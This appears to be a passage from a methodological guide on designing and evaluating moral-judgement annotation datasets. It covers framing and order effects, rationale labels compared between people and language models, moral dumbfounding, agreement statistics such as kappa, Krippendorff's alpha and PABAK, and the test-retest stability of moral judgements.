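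Most of these experiments gave each wording to a different group, so it is unclear how many people would change their answer if the wording changed. If 60 per cent of one group permit an act and 40 per cent of another group do, the wording could affect the verdicts of anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent of people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore had the same people judge both versions for four types of framing effect. They concluded that their results strengthened the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgements.

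Ana's story can be slanted too. "Ana kept an injured man company" and "Ana left Ben waiting on his doorstep" are both true, but using only one of them encourages a particular verdict. The researcher can mention both people in one sentence, or write two versions and give each to half of the annotators. She should also keep the wording the same across cases she means to compare, as with the choice between "wrong" and "forbidden".

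### Letting annotators reconsider

People remove some inconsistencies when they judge the same cases again. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference study, had 1,313 people use a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. At first, participants gave the two cases different ratings in 62 per cent of the pairs. When they judged every case again, they narrowed the gap in 63 per cent of the inconsistent pairs, closing it completely in 46 per cent, and widened it in 7 per cent.

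In the second round, the sum of each person's gaps fell by 23 per cent on average when people saw the cases separately again, and by 38 per cent when they saw the two cases in a pair together. A third group also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent. Their total fell by 48 per cent, but the difference from the second group wasn't statistically significant, so showing the cases together is probably enough.

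More consistent labels aren't necessarily better. An annotator who called one case wrong and a similar case acceptable can become consistent by changing either answer, but only one of those changes may reflect what she thinks. Seeing the two cases on one screen may also suggest to her that the researcher wants the same rating for both. Researchers should keep both rounds of answers so they can see which judgements changed and in which direction.

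Software can also prompt annotators to recheck their ratings. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of how morally acceptable 21,977 actions were, each set in the context of a picture. Their interface compared every rating with an AI model's prediction. If the two differed by at least one point out of five, the annotator had to confirm or change the rating, which the model couldn't overwrite. Annotators rechecked the ratings of 5,284 scenarios and changed them in 366, or 6.9 per cent.

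This may catch slips, such as a 1 that someone meant as a 5. It may also pull answers towards the model, because annotators may take a request to confirm an answer as a hint that the answer is wrong. The pull can't have been very large here, since even if every change went towards the model, it affected only 1.7 per cent of the scenarios. Park and colleagues also report that leaving out the reconfirmed scenarios changed the models' scores on one ranking measure by less than 0.01. That is weak reassurance, because the measure is insensitive. All six models scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on it, although they put clearly different scenarios in the right order only 53 to 62 per cent of the time.

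The design would bias the labels even if annotators felt no pressure. Suppose they make 100 slips, of which 60 disagree with the model and 40 happen to match it. If the prompt leads them to correct all 60, the 40 that remain all agree with the model. A researcher who tests a similar model on these labels will overestimate how well it matches human judgement.

She can avoid this by also asking annotators to confirm a random sample of answers, without telling them which answers differ from the model's predictions. If they change 7 per cent of the answers that differ and 6 per cent of the random ones, the model adds little. She should also keep the model's prediction hidden and record whether each change moved towards it.

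### Setting up the session and the pilot

With a fixed order, every annotator reads the same stories before Ana's case. The researcher can then compare annotators fairly, for instance to find out who is stricter, but any effect of the earlier stories influences all the labels for Ana's case. With a random order, the earlier stories vary between annotators. If order affected Ana's case as it did the diverted train, half of the annotators would average 3.2 and half 4.2. Their combined average would be 3.7, which favours neither order, but they would seem to disagree more than they do. A random order is better for most datasets, provided that the researcher records each case's position and can check whether it affects the labels.

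Close variants of a story need more care because order effects seem strongest among similar cases. If the stranger in Ana's story is injured in one version and bored in another, the simplest solution is to give each annotator only one version, preceded by unrelated stories. Showing both to the same person makes sense only when the researcher wants to know how that person treats the difference. She can also get a verdict unaffected by the comparison if she asks about one version alone before presenting the pair.

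The number of cases that fit into a session depends on their length. An annotator who needs four minutes to answer all the questions about Ana's duties will need 40 minutes for ten such stories. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, participants answered the second train case faster than the first (a median of 34 seconds, down from 49), so speeding up doesn't by itself prove carelessness. A better check is to place Ana's case third for some annotators in the pilot and last for others. If the group that sees it last chooses "can't tell" much less often, or fails more questions that have an obvious answer, the session is too long.

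The pilot should also compare two formats. The researcher assigns annotators to two groups at random, gives both the same instructions and varies only the format, such as whether they see Ana's case alone or beside another. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other say that Ana was permitted to stay. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 28 points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 100 in each, the margin is about 12 points, and the format almost certainly matters.

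If the two formats give similar results, she can use the cheaper one. If they don't, she shouldn't choose between them by agreement alone, because annotators may agree only on the detail the format makes prominent. She has to choose the format whose question matches what she wants to know, and publish the results of both so that others can see how much Ana's label depends on that choice.

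## Collecting reasons as well as verdicts

Even when annotators give the same verdict on Ana in every format, the researcher doesn't know why they gave it. Suppose Ines and Jonas both say Ana was wrong to stay. Ines objects because Ana broke a promise, and Jonas because Ben lost more than the stranger gained. To record the difference, the researcher needs a rationale label, which is the annotator's reason for a verdict, either picked from a list or written freely.

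### Four ways to record a reason

Suppose Ines cares mostly about the promise but also gives some weight to how badly Ben needed the job. The answer she can give depends on the format.

| Format | Ines's answer | What the researcher can't see |
|---|---|---|
| One category | Broken promise | That Ben's job mattered too |
| Several categories | Broken promise, harm to Ben | Which mattered more |
| Points divided among frameworks | Deontology 70, utilitarianism 30, virtue ethics 0 | Which duty, and which outcome |
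| Free text | "She gave her word, and he really needed that job" | How to count it alongside other answers |

Asking annotators to pick a single category is quick and gives answers that are easy to count, but as with traits, it makes people with mixed views leave something out. Letting them tick several categories avoids this, but ticking takes so little effort that some people will tick whatever sounds respectable. Asking them to divide points among the categories forces them to choose, but few people have weights in mind, and they need to understand the frameworks first. Free text doesn't suggest answers to annotators, but somebody has to read and classify it all.

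### What people tick

Machidon and colleagues used every format in the table except points. They took 100 items from each of the five ETHICS tasks, choosing ones that seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than on facts or giveaway words. Three people from a pool of five annotated each item.

| Task | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Morally wrong or not | If wrong, any of ten principles |
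| Deontology | Excuse reasonable or not | One of: impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right, morally wrong. If the annotator saw a moral issue, also any of the ten principles |
| Justice | Expectation reasonable or not | One of: deserved, not deserved, partial, not partial, other |
| Utilitarian | Which option is better | Free text |
| Virtue | Trait shown or not | Free text |

The ten principles were avoiding harm, truthfulness, keeping promises, justice, making amends, doing good, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. They come from the philosopher Robert Audi, who built on Ross's list of duties.

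Agreement on verdicts (0.881, kappa 0.755) was much higher than the overlap between the principles two annotators ticked (Jaccard index 0.420 for commonsense items and 0.265 for deontology). Some of this overlap would occur even if annotators ticked principles without reading the story, because some principles are so popular. On commonsense items, harm made up 41.3 per cent of the principles chosen and respect 18.4 per cent. Two annotators who each drew one principle at random in those proportions would match at least 22 per cent of the time.

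On the other hand, a low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree. If Ines ticks only "keeping promises" and another annotator ticks "keeping promises" and "respect", their index is 0.5, even though each might accept the other's answer.

Machidon and colleagues also gave the items to language models, including three leading commercial models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. These three matched the human majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of items. The overlap in principles between people and all the models tested was low, at 0.350 for commonsense and 0.235 for deontology, but the overlap between two people was barely higher.

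The models departed from people in a consistent direction, which is better evidence of a difference. When classifying excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent), while the three commercial models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0 per cent). In one item, somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and another person replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on how to pay a toll, but every model marked it morally wrong.

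Both answers are true, and the form allowed only one, so people and models may have differed only about which to put first. Another item is harder to explain this way. Someone is supposed to walk the dog soon but refuses because they walked him yesterday. All three annotators called this irrelevant, whereas several models called it morally wrong, which seems too severe for a weak excuse.

On deontology items, the models also chose keeping promises far less often than people did. It was the principle people chose most, with 26.9 per cent of their choices, while the models favoured harm, respect and justice. Newer models may do better, but a researcher who used models like these to label reasons could easily miss that many people condemn Ana for breaking her word.

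On the form's commonsense items, annotators gave a principle only if they judged the act wrong, so anybody who approved of Ana's staying would leave no reason. The researchers left the free-text reasons for the utilitarian and virtue items for later work, so the figures on reasons cover only one of the three frameworks.

The annotators also shared a broadly Central European background. There were five of them, and each labelled 300 items on average, so one person's habits could affect the results a good deal. In one justice item, a salesman thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators who labelled the item found this reasonable, but the commercial models didn't. It would be worth asking people elsewhere before concluding that the models disagree with people in general.

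### Rating frameworks and dividing points

A list of principles shows what Ines objects to, but not which family of theories her objection belongs to. Kumar and Jurgens (*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, 2025) asked about this more directly for UniMoral, a dataset in six languages. Annotators read a dilemma, chose one of two actions, and then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant four principles were to their choice: following rules (deontology), doing good for the majority (utilitarianism), respecting people's rights (rights-based ethics) and acting with good character (virtue ethics). They also rated eight influences, such as emotions, relationships and laws, and explained their choice in their own words.

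Collecting reasons takes time, so Kumar and Jurgens used two forms. In the long form, each annotator answered every question about seven scenarios. In the short form, each annotator recorded only a choice of action for thirty scenarios. With three annotators per scenario, this gave 582 long answers and 882 short ones in each language, so about 60 per cent of the answers include no reasons.

Rating every principle is better than picking one, because the same action can satisfy them all. Kumar and Jurgens illustrate the principles with a lost wallet. Handing it to the police follows the rules. Returning it to the owner respects the owner's rights, but it also follows a rule most people accept and shows good character. Annotators in every language group rated character highly, which may reflect people's difficulty in denying that their own choice was decent more than the influence of virtue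 ethics.

The ratings are harder to use when a program has to turn them into a single label. To test language models, Kumar and Jurgens took each annotator's highest-rated principle as the right answer and, if there was a tie, accepted any of the tied principles. If an annotator gave all four principles a 5, any prediction would count as correct.

Psychologists had already tried other solutions, including two that supplied scenarios for UniMoral. In Lawrence Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview, people justify their decisions in their own words, and a scorer assigns the reasoning to one of six stages of development. In James Rest's Defining Issues Test, people rank ready-made considerations by importance. A ranking avoids most ties, but it doesn't show how much more the first consideration mattered than the second.

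Dividing points can show this, at least in principle. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) used points to study how models move between theories as they reason. One language model divided 100 points among five frameworks for each step of another model's reasoning, and three graduate assistants with some training in ethics then did the same for a sample of steps. The frameworks were Kant's deontology, Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism and Gauthier's contractarianism. The last two both base morality on agreement, Scanlon's on principles that nobody could reasonably reject and Gauthier's on rules that self-interested people would accept in a bargain.

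The assistants classified text that a model had written, so the study can't show how well people divide points among their own reasons. Huang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.859 between the human scores and the model's. This measure compares the proportions in two sets of scores, and is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the sets have nothing in common.

Scores spread over five frameworks are bound to look alike, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. The table compares one of the splits printed in the paper (30, 25, 20, 15 and 10) with three possible answers from a second annotator.

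| Second annotator's points | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 (the same) | 1.00 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 (no preference) | 0.94 |
| 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 (the reverse order) | 0.78 |

Somebody who gave every framework 20 points without reading the text would score above 0.859 here, and somebody who ranked the frameworks in exactly the reverse order would score not far below it. Even against a more uneven split of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, giving every framework 20 points still scores 0.82. The assistants may well have agreed with the model, but this measure is weak evidence of it. Subtracting 20 from every score before comparing them would help, because the reversed answer would then score −1.

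The study's other results also suggest caution about fine-grained scores. The assistants judged that a shift from one framework to another was justified in 94.4 per cent of 90 cases, but the model's average score for justified shifts was about 0.19 out of 1. When the assistants rated the coherence of whole chains of reasoning from 0 to 100, they used only nine values, and 35 of their 90 ratings were 80. Their agreement on coherence was 0.395, where 1 would be perfect. An annotator who gives deontology 70 points may likewise mean only "mostly deontological".

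### Whether people invent their reasons afterwards

All four formats assume that annotators know why they reached a verdict, which many psychologists doubt. *Just wrong?* summarises the intuitionist view, in which a moral judgement appears suddenly in the mind, without awareness of any steps that led to it. If this view is right, Ines may have disapproved of Ana first and thought of the promise only when the form required a reason.

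Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested whether people can explain their own judgements. Visitors to a website read about runaway trains, and 89 per cent thought it permissible for a passenger to turn the train away from five people and towards one, while 11 per cent thought it permissible for a man to save the five by shoving someone off a footbridge. The researchers then asked people who had judged the two cases differently to justify their answers, and counted a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the cases and based the judgement on it.

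Hauser and colleagues excluded 267 of the 597 people for leaving the answer blank or adding assumptions to the story. Only 30 per cent of the remaining 330 gave a sufficient justification (41 per cent of those who had read moral philosophy and 27 per cent of the others). The researchers also used a more closely matched pair of cases, which differed only in whether the death was a means of saving the five or a side effect. Only 3 of the 23 usable answers for that pair were sufficient.

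These results may make people look more confused than they were. One of the discarded assumptions was that a man's body can't stop a train. Someone who believed that had an excellent reason not to push him, and wasn't necessarily inventing an excuse. If all 267 discarded answers had contained genuine reasons, 61 per cent of people would have been able to explain themselves. The real share must be lower, since some of those answers were blank, but nobody can tell by how much. The researchers also counted it as insufficient if someone cited the number of lives in one case and the rule against killing in the other. That person hasn't explained why the rule matters only on the footbridge, but has given a reason for each verdict.

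People seem to have access to some of their reasons and not others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, studied three principles: that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. When participants explained their judgements, they generally mentioned the principles about action and contact, but not the one about means. More people might tick the means principle if it were on a list of reasons, but the researcher couldn't tell whether they had recognised their own reason or just found it appealing.

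The best-known evidence against trusting stated reasons is moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a judgement after they run out of reasons for it. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20 per cent of the students said this was OK. An interviewer then countered every objection, mostly by pointing out that no harm was done, but the figure rose only to 32 per cent. Many of the other students said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Stanley (2019) mentions similar effects for other taboo acts, such as eating a pet dog.

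Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that these students had reasons all along. Royzman and colleagues first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep the secret scored 83, but the claim that neither they nor those close to them would suffer bad consequences scored 20.

They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their verdict. The average number of reasons they selected from a list fell from about 2 to 0.3, and 15 students endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed, even then, that the siblings' actions would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, they all agreed that they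 shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most explained they had felt under pressure or thought they had to assume nobody was harmed. So the interview had changed what they were willing to say while barely changing what they believed. In a third study that took account of students' beliefs about harm and their moral standards, Royzman and colleagues put the rate of true dumbfounding at about zero.

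This is a strong objection to the original interview, though it doesn't show that people always know their reasons. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a page of lecture notes, cites experiments in which a distracting mental task made people more dumbfounded. In one, the task didn't change their judgements. That suggests finding a reason takes separate effort after the judgement, but it doesn't show that the reason is false, because people might need the same effort to put a real reason into words.

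Results about incest may also exaggerate the problem for cases like Ana's. One explanation, from *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, is that people learn taboo acts are wrong without ever discussing why. They do discuss broken promises, often at length and with the person who broke them. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* points out that even Haidt and his colleagues expected ordinary reasoning about one of their stories, in which a man could save his wife's life by stealing. His conflict is much closer to Ana's than Julie and Mark's holiday is.

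People may find it easier to give reasons for judgements of character than for judgements of acts. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when justifying their opinion of someone who had done something offensive but harmless than when justifying their opinion of the act. An annotator who struggles to say why Ana's choice was wrong may still find it easy to say what it reveals about her.

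### What rationale labels can support

A rationale label is good evidence of which considerations an annotator is willing to defend, but weaker evidence of what caused the verdict. The same caution applies to models. Machidon and colleagues treat a model's reasons only as expressed reasons, not as a record of how it reached its answer. A company that trains a model on people's explanations may get one that produces explanations in terms people accept, but it can't assume that the model reaches verdicts the way people do.

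Labels can also reveal misunderstandings. An annotator who condemns Ana and ticks "dishonesty" may have assumed that Ana made up the story about the stranger. The researcher can then correct the wording instead of recording a moral disagreement that doesn't exist.

For Ana's case, the best compromise is probably to let annotators tick several reasons and then mark the most important one. This records mixed views and roughly what mattered most, without asking for precise weights. The researcher can build the list from free-text answers in the pilot and write each reason in plain words, such as "she had promised Ben" or "the stranger needed help". She should ask everyone for reasons, including those who approve of Ana, and offer "something else" and "I can't say why". One option should be plainly false, such as "Ana was drunk", to catch people who tick everything. Nobody should argue with the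 annotators about their reasons, because Royzman's students readily gave up reasons they still believed.

She can then check whether the labels help predict how people will judge new cases. Suppose 100 annotators say that Ana was wrong to stay, and half give the promise as their main reason and half give Ben's need for the job. She shows them all a new version in which Ben has already accepted a better job and wants to go to the interview only out of curiosity. If 35 of the 50 who cited the job now say that Ana was permitted to stay, but only 10 of the 50 who cited the promise do, the labels help her predict judgements, even if some annotators thought of their reason only after the verdict. If about 22 in each group change their minds, the labels barely help.

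Annotators who remember their first answer might change their verdict just to look consistent with it. Royzman and colleagues spread the surveys in their third study over six weeks, partly to reduce this kind of after-the-fact justification. A similar delay would make the test of Ana's labels more convincing.

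## Measuring agreement between annotators and over time

Suppose two annotators read 100 short stories, label the conduct in each "wrong" or "not wrong", and agree on 90. They might have agreed on many of those by chance, and the figure doesn't show whether either annotator would give the same answers next week. The researcher can estimate chance agreement from the labels she already has, but to check whether the answers are stable over time she has to ask the annotators again.

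### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual statistic for two annotators who sort the same items into categories:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the two annotators agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same proportions of answers but assigned them to items at random. If both say "wrong" half of the time, they will by chance both say "wrong" about 25 per cent of the stories and "not wrong" about another 25 per cent, so Pe is 0.50. If Po is 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. Kappa is negative if the annotators agree less often than they would by chance.

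Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each item, the researcher calculates the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two people say that Ana was permitted to stay and a third says that staying was forbidden, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 0.33. The average over all items is Po. Pe comes from the overall mix of answers. If 60 per cent of all answers are "permitted" and 40 per cent "forbidden", Pe is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. The formula assumes that every item has the same number of labels, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics.

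### Giving credit for near misses

Both kappas count every disagreement equally, which makes sense for categories but not for ratings, since a 5 is closer to a 6 than to a 1. Krippendorff's alpha takes the distance between answers into account. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents it as a measure of how far researchers can trust data from several observers. The formula is:

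α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between answers to the same item, and De is the average distance between answers drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses a distance function to suit the data. For categories, the distance is 0 if two answers match and 1 if they don't. For ranked data, it depends on how many of the collected answers lie between the two being compared. For interval data, it is the square of the difference, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

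The choice can matter enormously. Suppose that Gita and Hugo rate how bad four versions of the afternoon are for Ben, from 1 to 7:

| What happens to Ben | Gita | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| He rebooks for the next day | 1 | 2 |
| He arrives late but gets the job | 2 | 2 |
| He misses the interview | 5 | 6 |
| He misses the interview and loses his home | 6 | 6 |

The two annotators give the same rating to two items and differ by one point on the other two. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.36 if the researcher treats the ratings as categories, 0.82 if she treats them as ranks and 0.95 if she treats them as intervals. In the interval version, the observed disagreement (Do) is only 0.5, while the disagreement expected by chance (De) is about 9.6 because ratings drawn at random are often four or five points apart.

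Ranks are safer than intervals for most moral ratings, because using intervals assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 5 to 6. The choice is harder for duty labels, but categories are the better default because ranks would give partial credit to two annotators who disagree about whether Ana did wrong at all. The argument for ranks is that "forbidden" seems further from "required" than from "optional".

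### A statistic for each response format

| Response format | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Duty label, same two annotators | Cohen's kappa |
| Duty label, three or more annotators | Fleiss' kappa, or alpha for categories if some answers are missing |
| Seven-point rating | Alpha for ranks or intervals |
| Ranking of several outcomes | Kendall's tau for two annotators, Kendall's W for more |
| Pairwise comparison, with ties allowed | Alpha for categories |
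| Welfare estimate from −50 to +50 | Intraclass correlation, or alpha for intervals |
| Set of traits or reasons | Alpha with Jaccard distance |

Jaccard distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had annotators identify social influence techniques in texts, and used Krippendorff's alpha with this distance to compare annotators with one another and each annotator's earlier labels with their later ones. Unlike the Jaccard index alone, alpha corrects for chance agreement. Researchers can also write their own distance functions and use them with the R package *krippendorffsalpha*.

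An ordinary correlation is a poor measure of agreement on welfare estimates, because it equals 1 even when one annotator's estimates are always 20 points higher than another's. Some versions of the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between items, count such an offset as disagreement.

Gita and Hugo's ratings also show why researchers shouldn't rank agreement figures from different formats against each other. The same eight numbers produced an alpha of 0.36 or 0.95, depending only on which disagreements received partial credit. Real formats also differ in how many options they offer and how often annotators choose each one. So a researcher who finds an alpha of 0.80 for ratings of outcomes and a kappa of 0.45 for duty labels can't conclude that people agree more about outcomes than about duties. Nor can she rank agreement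 on verdicts against overlap in reasons. Zhao and colleagues could fairly compare ratings of Chinese paintings with pairwise comparisons because they turned both into rankings of the same paintings and applied the same statistic to them.

Many researchers interpret their agreement score using a scale of labels such as "moderate" and "substantial". James points out that not everyone accepts the cut-offs, and cites a proposal to use replications of the annotation as the benchmark.

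### When almost every answer is "wrong"

Kappa can be low even when annotators nearly always agree. In both columns of this table, two annotators agree on 90 of 100 stories:

| | Labels split evenly | Mostly "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "wrong" | 45 | 85 |
| Both say "not wrong" | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first says "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
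| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second column, each annotator says "wrong" 90 times. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of the stories. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem because kappa depends heavily on how common each label is.

The lower figure reflects a real weakness in the labels, although some researchers regard it as an error in the statistic because the annotators disagreed exactly as often as before. When the first annotator calls a story "not wrong", the second agrees in only 5 cases out of 10, compared with 45 out of 50 in the even set. A developer who wanted examples of acceptable conduct would therefore get rather poor ones from the second set. The lower figure is also much less certain. By a standard approximation, its margin of error is about ±0.33, compared with ±0.12 for the even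 set, so James has good reason to recommend publishing confidence intervals.

The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, removes the effect of prevalence. ("Bias" here means that one annotator uses a label more often than the other.) With two answer options, PABAK fixes chance agreement at 0.50 whatever answers people give, and the formula reduces to 2Po − 1. Both columns of the table then have a PABAK of 0.80.

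The main objection to PABAK is that it only rescales the percentage of agreement. If two annotators don't read the stories and each say "wrong" at random 95 per cent of the time, they will agree on about 90.5 per cent of the stories. PABAK is then 0.81, while kappa is 0. With two options, PABAK is the same as Bennett's S, a statistic from 1954. James writes that S assumes every category is equally likely and ignores imbalance in the labels, which limits its use.

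Gwet's AC1, which some researchers report alongside kappa for very unbalanced labels, estimates chance agreement differently. It would give the two annotators who didn't read anything 0.90, so it doesn't solve this problem either. A researcher with unbalanced labels should publish the four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer and see that the weak label is "not wrong".

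### What benefits someone and what is right

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested whether language models treat people of different genders and races equally in moral dilemmas. To score the models, they needed to know which option in each dilemma favoured the person described. Three annotators labelled 100 everyday dilemmas. They also said which option they would choose themselves, once from the story alone and once after reading a negative consequence of each option.

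| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which option benefits the person described? | 0.92 | 94–98% |
| Which option should be followed, from the story alone? | 0.32 | 65–68% |
| Which option should be followed, given the consequences? | 0.36 | 66–69% |

These kappas can be compared with one another because the same people judged the same stories, every question had two options, and chance agreement was about 50 per cent throughout. The pairwise figures imply that all three annotators agreed about the benefit in roughly 94 dilemmas, but about the right decision in only about half the dilemmas. Random answers would have been unanimous in a quarter.

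The annotators evidently read the stories carefully enough to see who gained. Missing information does not seem to explain much of their disagreement either, because reading the consequences barely raised kappa. However, this comparison is weak because the consequences were in the same spreadsheet row, so annotators may have glanced at them before giving their first decision.

The benefit question's higher kappa is not a good reason to prefer it. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students. Most annotators said that silence would benefit the friend, but most also said that the teacher should report the bullying. A researcher who used the benefit answer as the moral label because it was more reliable would be recommending silence. The benefit question isn't utilitarian either, since it leaves out the effects on the students.

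Nobody asked the annotators the same question twice in the same form, so we can't tell how far the low kappas reflect real moral disagreement rather than inconsistent answers. An annotator who finds two options almost equally good may pick one today and the other next week. Her answers will then differ from other people's even if they all see the dilemma in the same way.

### The same person a week later

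Test-retest stability is how consistently people give the same answers when asked again. To measure it, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* to judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The characters' names were different in the second session to make the stories harder to recognise.

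They counted any change of rating as a shift, and a shift from one side of the midpoint to the other as a reversal.

| Dilemma | Correlation | Shifts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert poisonous gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Attract a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Kill one hostage so that the others can leave | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Smother a crying baby to save people in hiding | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
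| Push a man off a footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the ratings changed within a week, and one in seven moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. These reversals averaged 3.56 points, so they weren't just small shifts around the midpoint. About another 11 per cent of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint.

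The organ case has the fewest changed answers but the second-lowest correlation. Probably almost everyone condemned the killing, so the ratings varied little and a few large changes lowered the correlation. This is the prevalence problem in another statistic, and a reason to report how many people changed their answers as well as the correlation.

Reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few careless ones. Fifty-four per cent of participants reversed at least one of their six judgements, but only about 5 per cent reversed three or more. If everyone had had the same 14 per cent chance of reversing their judgement on each dilemma, about 60 per cent would have reversed at least one, which is close to the observed figure.

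### Whether reasons explain the changes

Some of these people may have thought again and found a better answer, which would make their second answers better labels than their first. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited participants back after another 6 to 8 days and used the answers of 241 people to test this idea in three ways.

They first checked whether the changes lasted, as a change made for a good reason generally should. Most didn't. People who had shifted on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about three times the odds of shifting again between the second and third, compared with people who hadn't. For reversals, the ratio was about five.

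Next, they tested whether reflective or open-minded people changed their judgements more often, using three standard questionnaires. None predicted shifts, and two predicted reversals very weakly, in opposite directions. This is the least convincing of the three tests, because the items on one questionnaire barely correlated with one another.

Finally, they asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas between sessions or discussed them with somebody. Although 46.5 per cent had, only 16.2 per cent said they had changed their minds as a result. These people accounted for about 17 per cent of the shifts between the first two sessions and 19 per cent of the reversals. Participants may have forgotten some changes of mind, but thought and discussion could be the main explanation for the shifts only if they had forgotten most of them.

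### Other dilemmas and questionnaires

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had already found a correlation of 0.66 between adults' judgements in two sessions at least eight days apart. They asked 122 participants whether the action in each of five sacrificial dilemmas was appropriate, yes or no, and interpreted this correlation as a sign of high consistency. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their own result as a replication.

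The two figures measure different things, though. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and then averaged the correlations. Random changes partly cancel out in a person's average, so 0.66 is more impressive for a single dilemma than for an average of five. Both correlations also mainly reflect people's positions relative to one another. If everyone became one point more lenient, the correlation would still be 1, even though every rating had changed.

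In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that judgements about sacrificial dilemmas were no less stable than responses to the general statements on moral questionnaires, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." He had expected them to be less stable. Sacrificial dilemmas may seem unusually hard to answer consistently because they are designed to set one moral concern against another. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks how far people agree with statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its test-retest correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 over about five weeks in one study, and from 0.46 to 0.75 over a month in another. On the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, which covers matters such as family, property and returning favours, they ranged from 0.66 to 0.87.

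Rehren also counted shifts and reversals in another team's data on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with much longer gaps:

| Judgements | Gap | Shifts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sacrificial dilemmas | 6–8 days | 30–56% | 8–20% |
| Questionnaire statements, by topic | About 1 year | 34–45% | 10–15% |
| Questionnaire statements, by topic | About 2.5 years | 44–51% | 13–20% |

People changed their answers to the dilemmas about as often in a week as they changed their answers to the statements in two and a half years. If moral views drifted steadily, the longer gap should have produced far more change. The questions were different, so this is only suggestive, but much of the instability may appear as soon as people are asked a second time. If so, researchers could detect most of it by repeating the questions after a week instead of a year.

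### Ten sessions about kidneys

Two sessions can show that a person's answer changed, but not whether they have a usual answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore ran ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. The results cover 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, where each repeated pair appeared twice per session.

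Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they favoured more often in a given pair, so it can't fall below 50 per cent. In the second study, stability was at least 99 per cent for the three uncontroversial pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent for the three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people made the same choice every time for all six pairs.

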